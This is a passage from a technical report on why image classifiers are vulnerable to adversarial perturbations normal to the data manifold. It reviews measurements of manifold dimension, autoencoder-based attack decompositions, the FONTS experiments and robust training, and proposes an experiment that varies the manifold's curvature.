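|N(x)| < p²√m / (2LS²),

then a normal perturbation of length at most about 2|N(x)|/p changes the label. In the same million-pixel example, S is about 1.7 before training. Even if training raised it to 10, a normal gradient of 0.5 would guarantee a perturbation no longer than four times the output, for all outputs up to about 3.9. That is at most 1.6 percent of the image's length. For smooth activations, then, a large normal gradient does yield a short label-changing perturbation on a curved manifold, as long as the output and the singular value stay moderate. The derivation does not show that training produces such a gradient.

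Melamed and colleagues explain that plain ReLU would require a bound on the number of neurons that switch. This number depends on the data and on weights that training has fitted to the data. Such a bound exists for random Gaussian inputs, but they wanted to allow any data in the subspace. They also need the activation's slope to stay above zero, because with plain ReLU nearly all neurons could be inactive at x, leaving hardly any gradient.

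If j of the m neurons switch on or off along the step, the gradient changes by at most S√(j/m), where S is the largest singular value of the normal part of the weights. This bound was also calculated for this report. In the 500-neuron example, S is about 0.73 and roughly 11 neurons switch, so the gradient changes by at most 0.11. The guaranteed step is then about 2.6, close to the linear estimate of 2 and far below the 64 of Theorem 5.1. Nobody has bounded j for a ReLU network trained on a general curved manifold.

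Measurements suggest that linearity holds less well in the directions that matter to an attacker. Melamed and colleagues took steps from test images in random directions and along the gradient, and measured the ratio of the change in the gradient to its initial length. The ratio was very small for random steps and larger for steps along the gradient. Its average was nearly the same for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many coordinates. Melamed and colleagues count this as evidence for near-linearity because the ratio did not grow, but by their definition it should shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows.

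The networks in that test had also been trained to resist attacks, which probably makes them more linear than ordinary networks. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how sharply the decision boundary bends near CIFAR-10 test images. The boundary was more curved within subspaces built from adversarial directions than within random subspaces, and adversarial training made it flatter.

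## What measurements on trained networks show

### How flat and how thin image data are

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions, or components, in which a dataset varies most. Capturing 95 percent of the variance takes 153 components for MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10. Melamed and colleagues found that capturing 90 percent takes 86 and 98. PCA fits one flat subspace to the whole dataset, so it also counts directions that the data span only because the manifold curves.

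Nonlinear estimators instead use each image's nearest neighbours. A smooth surface is nearly flat at small scales, so these estimators should recover the intrinsic dimension q whatever the surface's overall shape. Haldar and colleagues report two such estimates for each dataset: 13.4 and 14.9 for MNIST, and 27.7 and 31.7 for CIFAR-10.

If MNIST were one flat piece of 14 dimensions, 14 components would hold all of its variance, but it takes 153 to hold 95 percent. Curvature would explain this, but so would several flat pieces that point in different directions. Ten flat pieces of 14 dimensions, one for each digit, can together span about 150 dimensions. (Neither paper makes this comparison.) Images of the digit 2 alone span about 534 dimensions, which suggests that single digits aren't flat 14-dimensional pieces either, though noise in the pixels could account for part of that.

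The nonlinear estimates are also unreliable. Local PCA, which fits a small flat patch to each neighbourhood, estimated 38 dimensions for MNIST and 9 for CIFAR-10, reversing the order of the two datasets. One likely reason is that in this many dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far enough apart for the surface to bend considerably between them. If n points fill a q-dimensional ball evenly, the one nearest the centre is typically about n^(−1/q) of the radius away. That is 46 percent for 60,000 images and q = 14, and 70 percent for 50,000 images and q = 30.

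The gap between the two kinds of estimate is some evidence that image data are not flat. But it doesn't measure the curvature or the reach, and a theorem about curved manifolds would probably need at least one of them.

### Tests with data in a subspace

In an experiment on a 28-dimensional sphere, Melamed and colleagues found that smaller initial weights helped against attacks orthogonal to the data's subspace but not against attacks within it. They found the same pattern with real images when they reduced MNIST to its first 32 principal components, trained the same kind of three-layer network and attacked 200 random points with PGD. This matches the theory's prediction and is good evidence that the mechanism still operates with an extra layer.

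However, neither dataset tests the open case, because both lie in a proper subspace of the input space, with roughly 750 directions orthogonal to all the data. On the sphere, the attack within the subspace mixed the radial direction with 28 tangent directions. On MNIST, the projection itself made the data flat. Running the same test on the original images would have been closer to the open problem, because training could then have changed the weights in nearly every direction.

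One of their small demonstrations looks like an exception. They placed 25 points on a grid at height 0.5 in three-dimensional space. This plane misses the origin, so the points span all three dimensions, and each update to a neuron can change its vertical weight. The boundary still passed close to the points, and it still moved away when they used smaller initial weights or L2 regularisation. But the network had biases. An update that changes a neuron's bias by c changes its vertical weight by c/2, so without regularisation the vertical weight minus half the bias never changes. An untrained component therefore survives here too, in a combination of weight and bias. (This explanation is not in the paper.)

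### Attacks split with an autoencoder

To test their dimpled manifold model on real images, Shamir and colleagues first had to estimate the manifold. They used autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short code and then reconstruct it. Changing one number in the code slightly and decoding the result gives a slightly different image. The resulting differences, one for each number in the code, span the estimated tangent space. The codes had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet autoencoder only on goldfish and white sharks.

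They then attacked ordinary classifiers, including a ResNet50 for ImageNet, and divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its tangent part. A high ratio means the perturbation points mostly off the manifold. They also measured how much of the change in the network's output the tangent part produces by itself. In another experiment, they restricted the attack to tangent or normal directions and recorded the average perturbation length needed to change the label.

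| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Length ratio, random vector | 7.0 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Length ratio, attack | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Effect of the tangent part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Length needed, any direction | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Length needed, normal directions | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Length needed, tangent directions | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |

The normal attacks need hardly more length than the unrestricted ones, and the tangent attacks need about four to six times as much. This is weaker evidence than it appears that networks are fragile mainly off the manifold, because nearly all directions are normal and a random vector is already almost orthogonal to the manifold. The unrestricted attacks pointed off the manifold more than a random vector would only on CIFAR-10, and not by much. On MNIST, the tangent part made up about 7 percent of their squared length, compared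 with 2 percent for a random vector. Shamir and colleagues suggest that this may be because a linear classifier can already separate the digits well.

The small effect of the tangent part, shown in the other rows, mostly follows from its small length. If a network is linear over the length of the attack and the attack follows its gradient, the tangent part's share of the effect equals its share of the squared length. The length ratios give expected shares of about 7, 3 and 3 percent, and the measured shares were 8, 4 and 2 percent.

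The measured lengths also help test whether sorting attacks into normal and tangent ones misses much of the risk. The earlier formula for a linear network, 1/δ² = 1/δ_N² + 1/δ_T², uses the normal and tangent lengths to predict a shortest step of 1.01 for MNIST, 0.301 for CIFAR-10 and 0.150 for ImageNet. The measured values were 1.01, 0.30 and 0.149. The paper by Shamir and colleagues does not include these calculations. Mixing normal and tangent directions therefore helped attacks almost exactly as much as it would on a linear network, with no sign of the narrow spikes that make mixed attacks so much stronger in the construction by Zhang and colleagues. However, these are averages over images, and PGD could miss very narrow spikes because it only follows the gradient.

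Shamir and colleagues also tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary while a ResNet50 trained. The distance fell quickly during the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. They interpret this as the boundary first clinging to the manifold and then forming dimples. The measurement is consistent with that interpretation, but distance doesn't measure the boundary's direction, so a boundary that came close to the images without lying along the manifold could produce the same curve.

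### A dataset with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues avoided most of the estimation problem by building a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. It contains 28 × 28 pixel images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so the manifold consists of pieces of at most six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. Rotating a letter moves its image along a curve in pixel space, so these pieces are curved. Of the experiments considered here, this one is closest to the open case.

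They trained convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked 1,000 test images with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. To find the point of the manifold nearest to a perturbed image, they searched over the transformations while keeping the letter and typeface fixed. The nearest point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

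So label-changing perturbations nearly normal to a curved manifold exist in trained networks. These networks were trained with Adam, weight decay and batch normalisation, so the 2023 argument that some weights never change doesn't apply to them directly. The mechanism proved for linear subspaces therefore cannot by itself explain their fragility.

The near-orthogonality is less informative, because almost any perturbation would have passed this test. With six tangent directions out of 784, a random perturbation has less than 1 percent of its squared length along the manifold, and its distance from the tangent space is 99.6 percent of its length.

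The experiment also did not test whether the perturbations were shorter than the reach. A change of 0.3 in every pixel has a Euclidean length of 8.4, so the budget allowed much longer steps than the average attacks in the table above. The search kept the letter fixed, so it could not detect whether a perturbed A had come closer to some B than to any A.

The true manifold is not known for EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST that includes handwritten letters, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it near each test image by the subspace through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The perturbations were again almost orthogonal to this subspace. However, 94 percent of a random vector's squared length also lies outside a 50-dimensional subspace, so the same caution applies.

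They also searched for errors on the manifold by changing, within a limit, the numbers that generate the image, such as the angle and the shear. For the real datasets, they used a separate generative model for each class, which was meant to keep the true label unchanged. They found on-manifold adversarial examples, but these were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

On-manifold attacks succeeded less often as the training set grew, and their success rate closely followed the test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. The success rate of ordinary attacks on FONTS barely changed, except in adversarially trained networks. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that dense sampling of the manifold makes nearest-neighbour classifiers robust, but the other networks showed no such improvement over a 160-fold increase in data,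 which casts doubt on the idea that denser sampling is enough.

### Robustly trained networks

The input gradients of robustly trained networks often highlight the parts of an image that people would call relevant, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose that this is because robust training removes sensitivity mainly in the off-manifold directions.

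They call a network off-manifold robust if normal noise changes its output much less than noise in all directions does. For very small Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared change in the output f is about σ²‖∇f‖². Noise confined to the normal space gives σ² times the squared length of the normal gradient. The ratio of the two is therefore

‖normal gradient‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

which is also the share of the squared gradient that lies outside the tangent space. Their Theorem 1 states this equivalence for any manifold, because it needs only the tangent space at one point. For larger noise, as Srinivas and colleagues note, one would need assumptions about curvature, since a long normal step may meet another part of the manifold.

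A gradient in a random direction would have a ratio of about 0.99 on CIFAR-10 if q = 30. The networks that Srinivas and colleagues trained for robustness were instead less sensitive off the manifold than on it, whether the training penalised large gradients, averaged predictions over random noise, or used adversarial examples. Networks with stronger off-manifold robustness had gradients that more closely resembled those of generative models.

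The penalty or noise in these methods treats all directions alike and uses no information about the manifold. The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to fit the labels, but sensitivity normal to it contributes little to the fit on clean data, so training reduces the normal sensitivity more. This effect, which L2 regularisation also has when the data lie on a linear subspace, suggests that a large codimension does not force a network to be fragile.

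It is unclear how far this evidence answers the open problem. The ratio can be small even when the normal gradient is large, if the tangent gradient is larger still, and the length of a label-changing step depends on the normal gradient relative to the output. Srinivas and colleagues also make their main claim about a "signal manifold", which keeps only the parts of the image that help to determine the label. Changing the background in a photograph of a bird can move the image off the signal manifold while keeping it on the data manifold, so robustness to such a change is not robustness to perturbations normal to the data manifold, which are the ones the open problem concerns.

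### Fifty attacks at right angles

All of these experiments date from 2023 or earlier and used image classifiers that are small or old by current standards. In 2026, Paiton and colleagues added a method that needs no estimate of the data manifold, but they too used ResNets on CIFAR-10, so their results provide little evidence about large current models.

In one experiment, researchers took 100 correctly classified test images, ten from each class, and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed each image's label. They then searched for the shortest one orthogonal to the first, then for one orthogonal to both, continuing up to 50. In the standard network, even the last perturbation was hard to see. In the adversarially trained network, the perturbations became visible at about the twentieth. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly from one perturbation to the next, with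 most of the growth in the first few steps. Random directions within the subspace spanned by the perturbations usually met the boundary at distances not much greater than those along the perturbations themselves.

An exactly linear classifier could not produce this result. With ten classes, only nine boundaries separate an image's class from the others, and each step of the search eliminates at least one, so after at most nine steps no orthogonal direction would change the label. (This argument is not in the paper.) Near-linearity therefore describes the shortest attacks, as in the table above, but not the boundary's shape across many directions.

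The curvature measurements support the same conclusion. The decision boundary curves more between a test image and an adversarial example than between two test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it farther from the images. The training method affected distance and curvature more than architecture or accuracy did, which favours the view that vulnerability depends on training.

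Paiton and colleagues chose directions that were orthogonal to each other, but not necessarily to the data manifold. A counting argument that is not in the paper shows that some of these perturbations must still leave the manifold. The tangent parts of orthonormal directions have squared lengths that add up to at most q, the manifold's dimension. If q is 32, the squared lengths of the normal parts of 50 such directions add up to at least 18, an average of at least 36 percent per direction. With 320 directions, the average would be at least 90 percent. If the boundary were still close in those directions, that would demonstrate fragility in largely normal directions without estimating a tangent space, although it would still depend on the estimate of q.

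### The problem of estimating tangent spaces

The manifold of natural images is unknown, so studies must approximate it with an autoencoder, a generative model, a set of neighbours or a linear projection before they can split a perturbation into normal and tangent parts. The error in this approximation can be larger than the perturbation itself.

In the experiments by Shamir and colleagues, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.76 for ImageNet. The normal attacks needed lengths of only 1.05, 0.305 and 0.152. An ImageNet photograph was thus about 250 times as far from the estimated manifold as from its adversarial example. The tangent space, too, belonged to the reconstruction and not to the photograph itself. (The paper also lists mean squared errors which, if they are per pixel, imply smaller distances of about 0.15, 0.55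 and 3.9. Those would still exceed the attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.)

Suppose that a network's gradient is purely normal to the true manifold, so the network has no sensitivity along it. If the estimated tangent space tilts towards that gradient by an angle φ, an attack restricted to the estimated space still works, at a length 1/sin φ times that of the unrestricted attack. To reproduce the tangent lengths that Shamir and colleagues measured, φ would have to be about 16 degrees for MNIST, 9 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. Errors of that size could explain all the on-manifold vulnerability in their table, though they don't give this calculation. However, the tangent parts of their perturbations did look meaningful, for instance opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2, which suggests that estimation error is not the only cause.

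The direction from a point to its neighbour can also be a poor approximation to a tangent direction. The line to a neighbour at distance h can make an angle with the tangent space whose sine is as large as h/(2τ), where τ is the reach. When h = τ, the angle can be as large as 30 degrees.

The dimension of the substitute also matters. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder encoded each image of a plane or car as 128 numbers, while the nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension that Haldar and colleagues report for these two classes range from 18 to 26. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their codes may be too long. If so, some directions they counted as tangent are actually normal to the data manifold. Their method is also not designed to measure curvature, because a ReLU decoder produces a surface made of flat pieces.

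### An experiment that would vary the curvature

None of these studies varies the curvature of the data while keeping q and d fixed. Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 does not isolate the effect of curvature, because the two datasets differ in dimension, classes and noise. The following design is a proposal, not a published experiment.

Take q = 100 numbers t_1, …, t_100, each between −1 and 1, and d = 200 input coordinates, two for each number. Map t_i to the pair

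(ρ sin(t_i/ρ), ρ(1 − cos(t_i/ρ))).

This formula bends a straight strip of length 2 into an arc of radius ρ. Distances along the manifold are the same for every ρ, so the data keep their size and density. When ρ is very large, the data are practically flat and half of all directions are normal to them, as in the favourable case of the 2023 theorems. At ρ = 1 the arc is strongly curved, but its reach is still 1. The tangent and normal spaces can be computed from the formula rather than estimated.

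Bending all 100 strips leaves no direction orthogonal to all the data, while bending only 50 at the same radius of curvature leaves 50 such directions. The experiment can therefore separate the effects of curvature and linear span, which changed together in the bent rim.

The labels should come from the t_i, so that the task stays the same as ρ changes. Two labellings would be useful. If the label is the sign of t_1, bending does not help predict it, because the second coordinate of each pair is the same for t_i and −t_i. If the label is whether |t_1| exceeds |t_2|, the second coordinates help predict it, so training may give them weight. Leaving out points near the class boundary would keep a gap between the classes.

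For each setting, one would train two-layer ReLU networks to the same margin, some from standard initial weights and some from much smaller ones. The main measurement would be the length of the shortest step normal to the manifold that changes the predicted label. It would be taken at several points during training and compared with ρ and with the network's output. The networks should also be tested with an attack that can move in any direction.

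The three views predict different results. If a large codimension is enough to make a network fragile, the normal step should stay short at every ρ, for both labellings and both sizes of initial weights. If fragility depends on training, the length of that step should vary with these settings. Fragility that comes from untrained weights should fade after long training when all 100 strips bend, and smaller initial weights should reduce it sooner. Fragility that training creates should persist with small initial weights, mainly under the second labelling. Slight bending might then be worse than none, as in the regression on a curve. If separating normal from tangent steps leaves out much of the risk, unrestricted attacks should succeed at lengths well below those given by the formula for a linear network.

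A version with images could use the artificial families that Koulakis and Seibold built.
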